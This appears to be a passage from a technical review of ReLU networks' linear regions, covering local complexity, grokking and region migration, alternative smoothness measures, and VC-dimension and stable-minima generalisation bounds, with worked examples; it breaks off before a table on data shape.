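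In image classifiers, the rank correlation between the number of regions on a path and the path's absolute deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that both measures put the paths in the same order. Gamba and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly random labels, which require a more irregular function. Absolute deviation rose in almost every case, while the number of regions rose for ResNet18 and fell for VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network.

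The term "local complexity" refers to two different quantities. Humayun and colleagues count the neurons whose boundaries cross a neighbourhood of an input in the actual network, which gives a number with no unit. Patel and Montúfar measure the amount of boundary per unit volume, averaged over slightly altered networks, and their result depends on the scale of the weights. The values can't be compared across papers, and the two quantities may not even change in the same direction. For example, weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks the weights, can lower the density while every boundary stays where it is and the neuron count doesn't change.

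## Judging generalisation from the regions of trained networks

Computing local complexity requires only a network's weights and some inputs, not labels. If it reliably predicted test accuracy, people could use it to judge a network when labelled test data are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from studies that tracked networks during training, and it supports some interpretations much better than others.

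### How boundaries move during training

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition or division. The networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did badly on new ones until they had trained for much longer. This late rise in test accuracy is known as grokking. Other researchers later produced it on image data by starting from unusually large weights.

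Humayun and colleagues looked for late improvement in a wider range of networks, on both ordinary test images and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. After each training step they made new adversarial examples from the test set with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. They used values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20, with 10 nudges per image (100 on MNIST).

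| Network | Data | What rose late |
|---|---|---|
| Four ReLU layers of 200 neurons | 1,000 MNIST images | Adversarial accuracy, from about 10,000 steps |
| The same, with initial weights multiplied by eight | MNIST | Test and adversarial accuracy |
| Five convolutional and two dense layers | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Adversarial accuracy |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial accuracy, from about 10,000 steps |
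| ResNet18 | Imagenette | Adversarial accuracy |
| Transformer with 12 layers | Shakespeare, predicting the next character | Adversarial accuracy |
| Transformer | Modular addition | Test accuracy |

After 200,000 training steps, the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 classified adversarial examples almost as well as ordinary test images. None of these networks used batch normalisation. Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity around training images, test images and random points, using the small radii given earlier.

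In most runs, local complexity dropped shortly after the start, rose until the network fitted its training examples, and then dropped again. The networks with enlarged initial weights skipped the early drop. In the MNIST networks, the late drop also happened around random points. To find where the region boundaries had gone, Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions on a plane through three training images. The boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network with enlarged initial weights, two windows at the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions late in training, while two windows of the same size elsewhere contained 32,018 and 33,273. They call this region migration, and it mostly involves neurons in the deeper layers.

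A network with one input shows what migration does and doesn't change. Let one class lie at x = −0.8 and the other at x = 0.8, and let the sign of the score

f(x) = (1/2a)(max(0, x + a) − max(0, x − a)) − ½

decide the class. The score rises from −½ at x = −a to ½ at x = a and is constant outside that interval. Migration corresponds to lowering a.

| | a = 0.9 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries within 0.2 of each training point | 1 | 0 |
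| Boundaries within 0.2 of the decision boundary, x = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score at x = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Slope at x = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 |

The two networks give the same prediction for every input, so they have the same test accuracy and the same true robustness. An attack that follows the slope can still fail against the network on the right, because the slope at the data is zero. Humayun and colleagues therefore also ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, on a network that grokked. Accuracy against those attacks rose late as well, so a vanishing slope probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

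### What the timing supports

Humayun and colleagues argue that grokking occurs because the network becomes linear in large regions around the training points, while the boundaries between its regions gather at the decision boundary. In their experiments, the late fall in local complexity always began before the late rise in accuracy, and changes to the training set-up tended to move the two together. In wider and deeper networks, and in those with more training data, the boundaries migrated earlier and robustness appeared earlier. Some amounts of weight decay hastened this migration and others delayed it.

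This is good evidence that the two changes go together, but wide and narrow networks differ in much more than where their boundaries lie, and no experiment moved the boundaries while holding everything else fixed. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why migration comes so late. The need to change the output sharply at the decision boundary could explain why kinks gather there, but that need exists from the start of training, so it doesn't explain the delay.

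In the MNIST networks of various depths, ordinary test accuracy peaked during the early fall in local complexity. In the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it peaked while local complexity was rising and then held steady through the late fall. In these networks, migration therefore coincided with better robustness but not with better generalisation. It coincided with both only in the networks that showed grokking on the test set.

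Humayun and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels and found that using more of these images prolonged the rise in local complexity and delayed migration. Migration still took place, even though nothing learned from random labels carries over to new images. Local complexity can therefore fall late in training in a network that hasn't generalised, which further weakens the link between local complexity and generalisation.

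Batch normalisation is the hardest case for the claim. When Humayun and colleagues added it to the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, local complexity was higher throughout, its early fall disappeared, and adversarial accuracy showed no late rise, though their summary table lists the rise as absent or much delayed. Their explanation is that batch normalisation keeps pulling boundaries towards the data. It places each neuron's threshold at the batch average of the neuron's weighted sums, which is the position with the smallest average squared distance to those sums. If the sums are 1, 2 and 6, a threshold at their average of 3 gives a total squared distance of 14, while a threshold at 2 gives 17.

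Local complexity did eventually fall in that network, though by less than without batch normalisation. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation that Humayun and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet data, it kept rising for as long as they measured it. Nearly all high-performing image classifiers of this kind use batch normalisation, so having many boundaries near the data is clearly compatible with good test accuracy. Comparing the local complexity of a network that has batch normalisation with that of one that doesn't is therefore not useful for judging generalisation.

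### The objection that neighbouring regions are alike

Gamba and colleagues argued in 2022 that the density of regions is a fragile measure of a trained network, because a network with far more weights than it needs can have many neighbouring regions that compute nearly the same affine function. They instead proposed absolute deviation, which measures how far the network's output departs from a straight line along a path.

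They compared the two measures near the data. For each of 1,024 training images, they made a closed path through eight versions of the image, each shifted slightly along a circle, and computed both measures along it. Then, for pairs of networks in which one had clearly learned a less smooth function, they calculated the share of paths on which each measure was higher for that network.

| Network expected to score higher | Compared with | Architecture | Absolute deviation | Regions |
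|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without altered copies of the images | Trained with them | VGG8 | 98% | 66% |
| | | ResNet18 | 100% | 3% |
| Trained with 20% noisy labels | Trained with clean labels | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| | | ResNet18 | 100% | 95% |
| Trained with clean labels | Untrained | VGG8 | 100% | 100% |
| | | ResNet18 | 100% | 79% |

Both measures usually distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. For the other comparisons, the region count's results depend on the architecture. The 66% in the first row also varied widely between runs.

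Gamba and colleagues' most useful experiment concerns double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. They trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels for 400 epochs, without any technique to discourage overfitting.

| Base width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
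| Up to 4 | Above 30% | Falls | Low | Rise |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero | Rises to its peak | Rises to its peak | Rise |
| 16 to 64 | Zero | Falls again | Falls | Rise |

Past the peak, wider networks have more regions but lower test error, since their regions become more alike. Absolute deviation peaks at the same width as test error, although Gamba and colleagues computed it from training images alone. Across all their experiments, networks with the same region count had very different test errors, while absolute deviation followed test error more closely. Gamba and colleagues propose it only as a standard for checking region counts, not as a new measure of generalisation.

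Gamba and colleagues also counted regions near the data, so measuring there doesn't answer the objection. The two versions of local complexity, by Humayun and colleagues and by Patel and Montúfar, don't answer it either, because both ignore how much the slope changes at a boundary. Humayun and colleagues partly make up for this with exact maps that colour each region by the size of its slope and show the steepest regions concentrated at the decision boundary.

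Their comparisons over time are also safer than comparisons between networks of different sizes, because the number of neurons in a single network is fixed. When they varied the width of MNIST networks, the peak local complexity around training points rose between 20 and 1,000 neurons per layer and was lower at 2,000. Gamba and colleagues saw no such decline in their region counts, but they used different data, a different architecture and a different measure.

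The linear mapping number comes closer to answering the objection. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) describe it in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*. It starts from a table that gives each pair of inputs a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfectly linear relation between them. Dividing the table's eigenvalues by their sum gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and the linear mapping number is

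2^(−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ).

For two inputs whose matrix entry is 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, the proportions are ½ and ½, and the linear mapping number is 2. If the entry is 1, the linear mapping number is 1. An entry of 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 and a linear mapping number of 1.22. Two regions with nearly the same affine function should therefore count as little more than one. In simple examples with sharply different regions, the linear mapping number equals the number of linear regions.

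### Networks that learn without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images, usually by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Contrastive methods also push the outputs for different images apart. Self-distillation methods instead rely on features of the architecture to prevent collapse, in which every image gets the same output.

Muthivhi and van Zyl trained the same small network with seven methods for 100 epochs on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and counted the regions on a plane through three training images.

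| Method | Type | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Uses labels | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SupCon | Uses labels | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| Triplet loss | Uses labels | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | Contrastive | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
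| SimSiam | Self-distillation | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | Self-distillation | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

They emphasise that self-supervised networks reach comparable accuracy with far fewer regions. The best example is SimCLR on MNIST, which has about a third as many regions as the classifier and is 4.5 percentage points less accurate. But the table does not support the idea that fewer regions mean better generalisation. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between region count and accuracy is about 0.6 on both datasets, so methods with more regions tend to be more accurate. The main exception is MoCo, which has many regions and the lowest accuracy on both datasets. Seven methods are too few to establish a rule, and each region count comes from one plane.

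The same work also uses region counts to detect collapse, which is more promising. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed the part of SimSiam that prevents collapse and followed the network for 700 steps. Collapse is usually detected from a shrinking spread in the network's outputs. That spread peaked at step 100, fluctuated, and began its steady decline only around step 400. The number of regions had dropped to about 5% of its initial value by step 150, some 250 steps earlier, though this was only one artificial case.

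### Fewer regions on harder tasks

A falling region count can also mean that a network has failed to learn its training data. *Expressivity Saturation* reports an experiment on networks with three layers of 32 ReLU neurons, trained on random points in a square with random labels. All the networks started with about 1,150 regions in the square.

| Training points | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
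| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

With 10,000 points, the network didn't form a useful decision boundary and ended up with fewer than 4% of its initial regions. With 5,000 points, it had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs of training with Adam (a widely used form of gradient descent) and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent, both fewer than at the start. The pattern was weaker with three inputs, where training lasted 100 epochs. Networks of the same size had 12,209 regions after training on 10,000 points and 6,163 after training on 100,000.

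These counts measure how well the network fits its training set. They cannot be evidence about test error, because no network can predict random labels better than chance, so the network with 4,229 regions and the one with 41 would do equally badly on new points.

### Adding regions on purpose

Most of these studies compare region counts with accuracy without controlling either. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) comes closer to an experiment on the regions themselves by adding a penalty that draws region boundaries towards the training data early in training.

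For each layer, the penalty takes the Euclidean length of the vector of pre-activations at a training point, divides it by the number of neurons, and averages over the batch. A layer with two neurons and pre-activations 3 and 4 has a length of 5 and a penalty of 2.5. Earlier layers count more than later ones, and in the small networks the penalty shrinks steadily to zero during training. The reasoning is that a neuron with a small pre-activation has its boundary close to the input. This holds only if the slope stays the same, because a network can also shrink its pre-activations by shrinking its weights, which does not move the boundaries. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the distances to the boundaries directly and found that they were shorter with the penalty.

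They used 500 points in a square and two architectures, each with and without batch normalisation. In all four cases, the penalty increased the exact number of regions. The task loss fell faster, and test accuracy was higher in most epochs. They then applied the penalty to four standard image classifiers on ImageNet, running each three times. Accuracy was higher than without the penalty early in training, but by the end it was about the same or slightly better. They didn't count regions in these networks, and one of them used a smooth activation that has no linear regions.

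This penalty did no harm, though it should have if boundaries near the data were harmful in themselves. This is evidence against reading high local complexity early in training as a bad sign. It is weaker evidence about region migration, because the penalty fades and the network can then move its boundaries away. The extra regions may not have caused the faster start, since keeping pre-activations small can make training easier for other reasons. An experiment could test Humayun and colleagues' claim by pushing boundaries away from the data late in training, with the rest of the training set-up unchanged, and checking whether robustness improves.

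### Space folding

Another proposed indicator measures how much a network folds its input. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, follow the activation pattern along a straight path between two inputs. Each time a neuron switches, one sign in the pattern changes. If a neuron switches back, the pattern becomes more like the starting one again, even though the input keeps moving away. The space-folding measure is

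χ = 1 − (largest number of signs that differ from the start) / (total number of sign changes).

On the path from (0.9, 0.4) to (−0.9, 0.4) in the diamond network, the neurons switch as follows.

| x₁ | Neuron that switches | Signs that differ from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | s | 1 |
| 0.4 | t | 2 |
| 0 | x₁ | 3 |
| −0.4 | t | 2 |
| −0.6 | s | 1 |

The path has five sign changes and the largest difference is 3, so χ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. In the ReLU version, the same three neurons switch but none switches back, so χ = 0. A network with one hidden layer always has χ = 0, because a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once.

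The measure χ can depend on the direction of travel. A path through the patterns (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) has χ = 0.4, but the reverse path has χ = 0.6. Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) state in *The Space Between* that χ is zero exactly when the number of signs that differ from the first pattern never falls along the path. This is true if neurons switch one at a time, but not in general. For the patterns (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), that number is 0, 1 and 1, yet χ = 2/3 because the path has three sign changes.

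Sampling is another source of error. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* suggests that a path needs no more sample points than the network has neurons, on the grounds that it can't cross more regions than that. In a deep network, a path can cross far more. The folding network described earlier has 20 ReLU neurons and 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, so sampling it at 20 points would miss nearly all the folds. Calculating each switch in turn, as Gamba and colleagues do, avoids this error.

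The main experiment used MNIST networks with 60 hidden neurons arranged in 2 to 10 layers. Among the networks that trained well, Lewandowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.987 between depth and a summary of the folding values over all pairs of digits. This figure comes from the random seed with the best-performing networks and covers at most six architectures. Networks that trained poorly folded much less. Increasing the number of hidden neurons from 60 to 600 hardly changed the folding values, but it raised the share of paths with any folding from 35% to 97% in two-layer networks and from 44% to 99% in three-layer networks.

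From these results, they hypothesise that folding helps a network generalise, and *The Space Between* outlines a training penalty against low folding. However, the strong correlation is with depth rather than test error. Comparing networks that trained well with networks that trained badly also doesn't separate folding from everything else that went wrong. Like a region count, the measure ignores how much the output changes at each switch. A convincing test would compare networks of equal depth that all fit the training set but differ in test error.

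### Whether these readings predict grokking

To predict grokking, an indicator has to change before test accuracy does, and it must not change in the same way in networks that never improve. In the experiments of Humayun and colleagues, the late fall in local complexity meets only the first condition. Local complexity also fell late with random labels and, to a lesser degree, in the convolutional network with batch normalisation. The number of steps between the fall and the improvement also varies, so the fall can't be used to tell how much longer to train.

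De Mello Koch and Ghosh trained a transformer for a million steps, without weight decay, on division modulo 96 and on the multiplication table of S₅, the group of all rearrangements of five objects. On division, the training error was almost zero after about 5,000 steps, but the network didn't generalise until around 100,000. On S₅, test accuracy started to rise at around 100,000 steps and stopped rising several hundred thousand steps later.

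De Mello Koch and Ghosh tracked the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer, which measures how much the layer's output reveals about the input. It rose while the network fitted its training data and then fell. In both tasks, the fall began at about the same time as the second drop in test error and ended when test error reached its minimum. They conclude that learning has a fast fitting phase and a slow phase in which the network discards irrelevant detail. They see region migration as part of the slow phase, but didn't measure local complexity in these experiments.

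Their result is that two curves turn at nearly the same time. Because one of them is the test curve, the other adds little for someone deciding whether to continue training. The result also comes from two small algorithmic tasks, and both networks eventually generalised. A test of prediction would need to include runs that never generalise and make its forecast while test accuracy is still low.

### Which readings are evidence

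Absolute deviation, measured along short paths around training images, is the best-supported indicator of test error. It should be used to compare networks of the same type trained on the same data. In such comparisons, it peaked at the same width as test error and ranked smoother networks correctly, which region counts did not do. The main support is still a single study of two architectures on small images, so a large difference between two networks is stronger evidence than a small one.

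Local complexity is most useful within a single training run, when it is measured with the same radius throughout and at training, held-out and random points. It has to be interpreted together with training accuracy.

| Change in regions near the data | Training accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rising | The network is fitting its data; test accuracy may be rising too |
| Fall, long after the data are fitted | High and steady | Boundaries are moving away from the data; check adversarial accuracy |
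| Sharp fall | Low or falling | The network is failing to fit its data |

In self-supervised training, which has no training accuracy to monitor, a sharp fall in the number of regions is a reason to check for collapse. The late fall in the middle row is evidence that robustness may be about to improve. It is evidence of better test accuracy only if test accuracy was still low when the fall began, and even then it might be the kind that occurs with random labels.

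A gap between the region measurements at training and held-out points shows that the network treats examples it has seen differently from those it has not. Humayun and colleagues found a clear gap in fully connected MNIST networks but almost none in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The lack of a gap therefore does not prove that a network has generalised.

Region counts, whether for the whole input space or a single slice, are almost useless for judging generalisation, as are comparisons of local complexity between networks with different widths or normalisation. A network's folding value mostly reflects its depth. Accuracy on even a few hundred unseen labelled examples is better evidence of generalisation than any of these measures.

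## Proving generalisation bounds from the position of the hyperplanes

Local complexity and the other indicators above do not guarantee that a network will generalise. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Proofs of such bounds use hyperplanes in two ways. One kind of proof counts the cells that the training inputs cut the space of all weights into, and its result covers every setting of the weights. The other kind covers only weights at which gradient descent can settle, and limits each neuron according to how much data lies on the active side of its hyperplane.

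### Training inputs as hyperplanes in weight space

For a fixed input, a neuron's pre-activation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is a linear function of (w₁, w₂, b). The input (2, 1), for example, defines the plane 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 0 in the three-dimensional space of weights and biases. The neuron's pre-activation on this input is positive on one side of the plane and negative on the other. With m inputs there are m planes, and each cell of their arrangement corresponds to one labelling of the inputs as positive or negative.

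All the planes pass through the origin, so by the formula for central arrangements, m of them form at most 2R(m − 1, 2) cells. Three planes can form 8 cells, one for each way to label three points. Four planes form at most 14 cells, but four points have 16 labellings, so at least two labellings are always impossible. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a network is the size of the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way as its weights vary, so this neuron has VC dimension 3.

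Blumer and colleagues showed in 1989 that the number of examples sufficient to guarantee a low error on new data, whatever the data distribution, grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

### Counting the cells of a deep network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, carry out this count for deep networks with one output, whose sign is the label. For ReLU, the proof has four steps:

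1. Fix m inputs. A first layer of k₁ neurons has mk₁ pre-activations on them, each an affine function of the weights. Cut weight space where any of these is zero. Inside each cell, every first-layer neuron keeps the same sign on every input.
2. Inside a cell, each first-layer neuron outputs either zero or its pre-activation. A second-layer pre-activation is then a sum of products of second-layer and first-layer weights, which makes it a polynomial of degree 2. Cut each cell again where one of these polynomials is zero.
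3. Continue through the layers. In layer i the polynomials have degree at most i.
4. In each final cell, the output on each input is a single polynomial. Count its possible signs in the same way.

From the second layer on, the cuts are curved, so the formula for hyperplanes no longer applies. A lemma that goes back to Warren replaces it. If M polynomials of degree at most D have n variables, with M at least n, they produce at most 2(2eMD/n)ⁿ patterns of signs, where e ≈ 2.718. In layer i there are mkᵢ polynomials of degree i. Their variables are the Wᵢ weights and biases in all layers up to and including layer i. Multiplying over the L layers, output layer included, limits the number of labellings to the product of

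2(2e·m·i·kᵢ / Wᵢ)^Wᵢ for i = 1, …, L.

This product grows like a power of m, while the number of possible labellings, 2ᵐ, grows exponentially. Beyond some m the network can't produce them all. Solving for that m gives

VC dimension ≤ L + (W₁ + … + W_L) · log₂(4eS · log₂(2eS)), with S = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L.

The VC dimension of a network with W weights and biases and L layers is at most of order WL log W. The factor L appears because a first-layer weight is a variable in the polynomials of every later layer. If the neurons output only 0 or 1, each layer's output is constant inside a cell, so later pre-activations depend only on their own layer's weights, and the bound falls to order W log W at any depth.

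Bartlett and colleagues also construct ReLU networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times WL log(W/L), so for most shapes the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. Their networks store labels in the binary digits of their weights. If the labels for one group of inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the network stores the binary number 0.101. Its first layer selects the number for the input's group, the next layers read off the digits in blocks, and the last layers return the digit that corresponds to the input. With blocks of five digits, 13 layers and 11,090 parameters are enough to label 100,000 points in every possible way, about nine points per parameter. The method can't label many more points per parameter, because the network's size limits how many linear pieces it can have along a line, and reading the last digit of every whole number below 2ᵐ requires a function that switches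 between 0 and 1 about 2ᵐ times.

### The bound for a digit classifier

Take a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons and one output that separates even from odd handwritten digits.

| Layer | Neurons kᵢ | Weights and biases in the layer | Running total Wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 157,000 | 157,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 40,200 | 197,200 |
| 3 | 200 | 40,200 | 237,400 |
| 4 | 200 | 40,200 | 277,600 |
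| Output | 1 | 201 | 277,801 |

The running totals add up to 1,147,001, and S = 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 + 5 = 2,005. The logarithm is about 18.2, so the VC dimension is at most about 20.8 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this bound is nearly 350 times the size of the training set, which is too large to guarantee anything about the trained classifier.

Better constants would not make the VC bound useful here. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard networks easily fit random labels. If a network can fit every labelling of its training inputs, its VC dimension is at least the size of the training set, and a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. The VC dimension also depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels. A useful bound for networks with more weights than training examples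 has to depend on the weights found in training, on the data, or on both.

### Minima at which gradient descent can stay

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights against the slope of the loss, by an amount proportional to a step size η. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic. If its curvature in some direction is λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.5 and λ = 3, the factor is −0.5 and the weights approach the minimum in shrinking jumps from side to side. With λ = 5 it is −1.5 and the jumps grow. Let λ_max be the largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. A minimum is stable for this quadratic approximation exactly when

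λ_max ≤ 2/η.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a proof, adapted from earlier work, in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. Stability here concerns the weights and differs from the stability of accuracy in the next section.

A larger step size therefore leaves only flatter minima available. The condition can also hold at weights that are not at a minimum. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that λ_max tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, a regime called the edge of stability. The theorems below need only λ_max ≤ 2/η, so they cover any such point that training passes through, but they do not prove that training reaches one.

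### From flatness to a limit on each neuron

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, turn this condition into a limit on the neurons. They make the following assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, of any width, and computes f(x) = Σ vₖ max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ) + β. This excludes the diamond network.
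- The loss is ℒ = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², half the average squared error over n training examples.
- Every input lies within a distance R of the origin.
- The loss has second derivatives at the weights in question, which is true if no training input lies on a neuron's hyperplane.

Let cₖ = |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖. As in the section on recovering weights, this is the size of the change in slope across neuron k's hyperplane. Let Pₖ be the share of training inputs on the active side of the hyperplane, hₖ their average distance from it, and mₖ their average position. The argument has four steps:

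1. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the sum of two parts. One is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the data, where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The other is the average of the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ times the second derivatives of f.
2. The second derivatives of f only pair a neuron's outgoing weight with its own incoming weights and bias, which keeps them small. The part with the errors can lower the largest curvature by at most 2(R + 1)√(2ℒ).
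3. The largest eigenvalue of the other part is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output bias β contributes 1 to this. Neuron k contributes Pₖ²(‖wₖ‖²hₖ² + vₖ²(1 + ‖mₖ‖²)), and since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, this is at least 2cₖgₖ, where gₖ = Pₖ²hₖ√(1 + ‖mₖ‖²).
4. Combining these with λ_max ≤ 2/η gives

Σ cₖgₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2ℒ).

The left side is the network's total change of slope, with each hyperplane weighted by gₖ. The final theorem replaces gₖ by the smaller of its values for the two sides of the hyperplane, because reversing a ReLU neuron changes it only by an affine function. Earlier proofs assumed that the network fits every label exactly, which makes the errors zero and step 2 unnecessary. With noisy labels, that assumption would exclude the networks one wants to find.

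Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the network fits them exactly, and η = 0.5. The right side of the inequality is then 2 − ½ = 1.5. The table shows the largest change of slope that the inequality allows for a single neuron active to the right of its breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Active inputs | Pₖ | hₖ | gₖ | Largest change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.288 | 5.2 |
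| 1.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 34 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 168 |

The neuron at 1.9 can be over thirty times as steep as the one at 0.5, because it is active on only one point, which lies just past its hyperplane. The steepness of neurons that are active on few points is barely limited, and how much this weakens the generalisation bound depends on how many such neurons can be placed around the data.

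### With one input, stable minima cannot fit noise

With one-dimensional inputs, neurons with few active points must sit near the two ends of the data, so the limit is strong everywhere else. If n noisy points lie about 1/n apart, a function through all of them has slopes of order n and changes slope by about that much at most points, for a total change of order n². The weights gₖ in the interior don't shrink as n grows, so the curvature of the loss must also be of order n². Qiao and colleagues prove that, however wide the network is, gradient descent can't settle on an exact fit of noisy labels unless its step size is at most of order 1/n².

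They also prove that stable minima generalise strictly inside the range of the data, where the average squared error against the true function falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly the best possible rate for functions with a limited total change of slope. The result requires the training loss to have fallen below the noise level, which happened in their experiments, but they have no proof that gradient descent always achieves this. In the same experiments, larger step sizes gave functions with fewer breakpoints, and an intermediate step size gave the lowest error.

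When Liang and colleagues extend their bound from the interior to the full data range, the rate they can prove drops to n^(−4/11). They also show that, over this full range, no method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/2) for the functions that the weighted limit allows.

### Neural shattering in higher dimensions

With more inputs, the edge of the data is a surface, and there are many more directions in which a hyperplane can cut off a few points. Liang and colleagues study inputs drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A hyperplane at distance t from the centre cuts off a cap that contains a share of about (1 − t)^((d+1)/2) of the data when t is close to 1. Squaring this share and multiplying by the typical depth of the cap, 1 − t, gives

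g ≈ (1 − t)^(d+2),

up to a constant. At t = 0.9 this expression equals 0.001 for one input and 10⁻¹² for ten.

To prove an upper bound, Liang and colleagues split the ball into an inner ball of radius 1 − ε and a thin outer shell. Hyperplanes that cross the inner ball have weights of at least about ε^(d+2), which limits the total change of slope across them, so standard results apply. In the shell they allow the worst possible error, since it holds only a small part of the data. Choosing ε to balance the two contributions bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and expected error on new data, by a term of order n^(−1/(2d+2)) for every stable network. Flatness therefore implies generalisation, although the bound shrinks slowly as n grows.

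The lower bound comes from a construction that uses the shell. Place about ε^(−(d−1)) separate caps of depth ε² around the sphere, and give each cap one neuron that is active only there and rises to height 1. Each neuron has slope 1/ε² and weight (ε²)^(d+2), so it adds only ε^(2d+2) to the weighted sum. All of them together add about ε^(d+3), which is tiny. Now choose the sign of each neuron freely. A cap contains about nε^(d+1) training points, and if that number is around 1, noisy labels don't reveal the sign. This happens at ε = n^(−1/(d+1)). The caps hold a share of about ε² of the ball, so the average squared error is at least of order

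n^(−2/(d+1)) for d > 1.

The same lower bound holds for the generalisation gap. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve each expression, ignoring constants. The last column uses the rate n^(−1/4), which is known for networks trained with weight decay and does not depend on d.

| Inputs d | Lower bound | Upper bound | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.2 million | 16 |
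| 20 | 1,448 | 4.4 trillion | 16 |

The true rate for stable networks could be anywhere between the rates in the first two columns. The comparison with weight decay is conclusive only for eight or more inputs, because with fewer, the lower bound on the gap falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4).

A lower bound of this kind shows that the condition allows some bad networks, but not that gradient descent finds them. The experiments suggest that it does. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 points in ten dimensions, with label noise of variance 1. The true function was linear, so a network with no hyperplane inside the ball could have represented it exactly. With a step size of 0.9, each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering. The average squared error against the true function was 1.105, about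 what a network would get by copying the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055.

That comparison changes the step size and the weight decay together. Another experiment, with five inputs, isolates the step size better because it keeps the product of step size and training length constant. Larger steps left more neurons active on only a few points, and the weights of the neurons that remained active grew. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on n = 32 to 512 points. With one input the error fell quickly as n grew, but with five inputs it fell only like n^(−0.1). With weight decay it fell faster than n^(−0.5) in every input dimension they tried.

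### How the shape of the data changes the bound

Networks trained on images have hundreds of inputs, yet they generalise far better than these rates suggest. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this gap to the shape of the data. They keep the two-layer network and the squared loss but replace the uniform distribution on the ball with other distributions.

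The proof's main tool is half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. The middle of a symmetric cloud has a depth of about ½, and a point on its outer edge has a depth near zero. If a neuron's hyperplane crosses the region of depth at least T, then at least a share T of the data lies on each side of it, so its weight g can't be very small. Neurons whose hyperplanes miss this region are affine there. The proof splits the data into a deep part, where the limit on the neurons is effective, and a shallow part, where the error bound is proportional to the amount of data there. The earlier split into an inner ball and a shell is a special case.

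One family of distributions, with parameter α, places a share ε^α of the data within a distance ε of the surface of the unit ball. With ten inputs, the theorems give the following rates for the generalisation gap.

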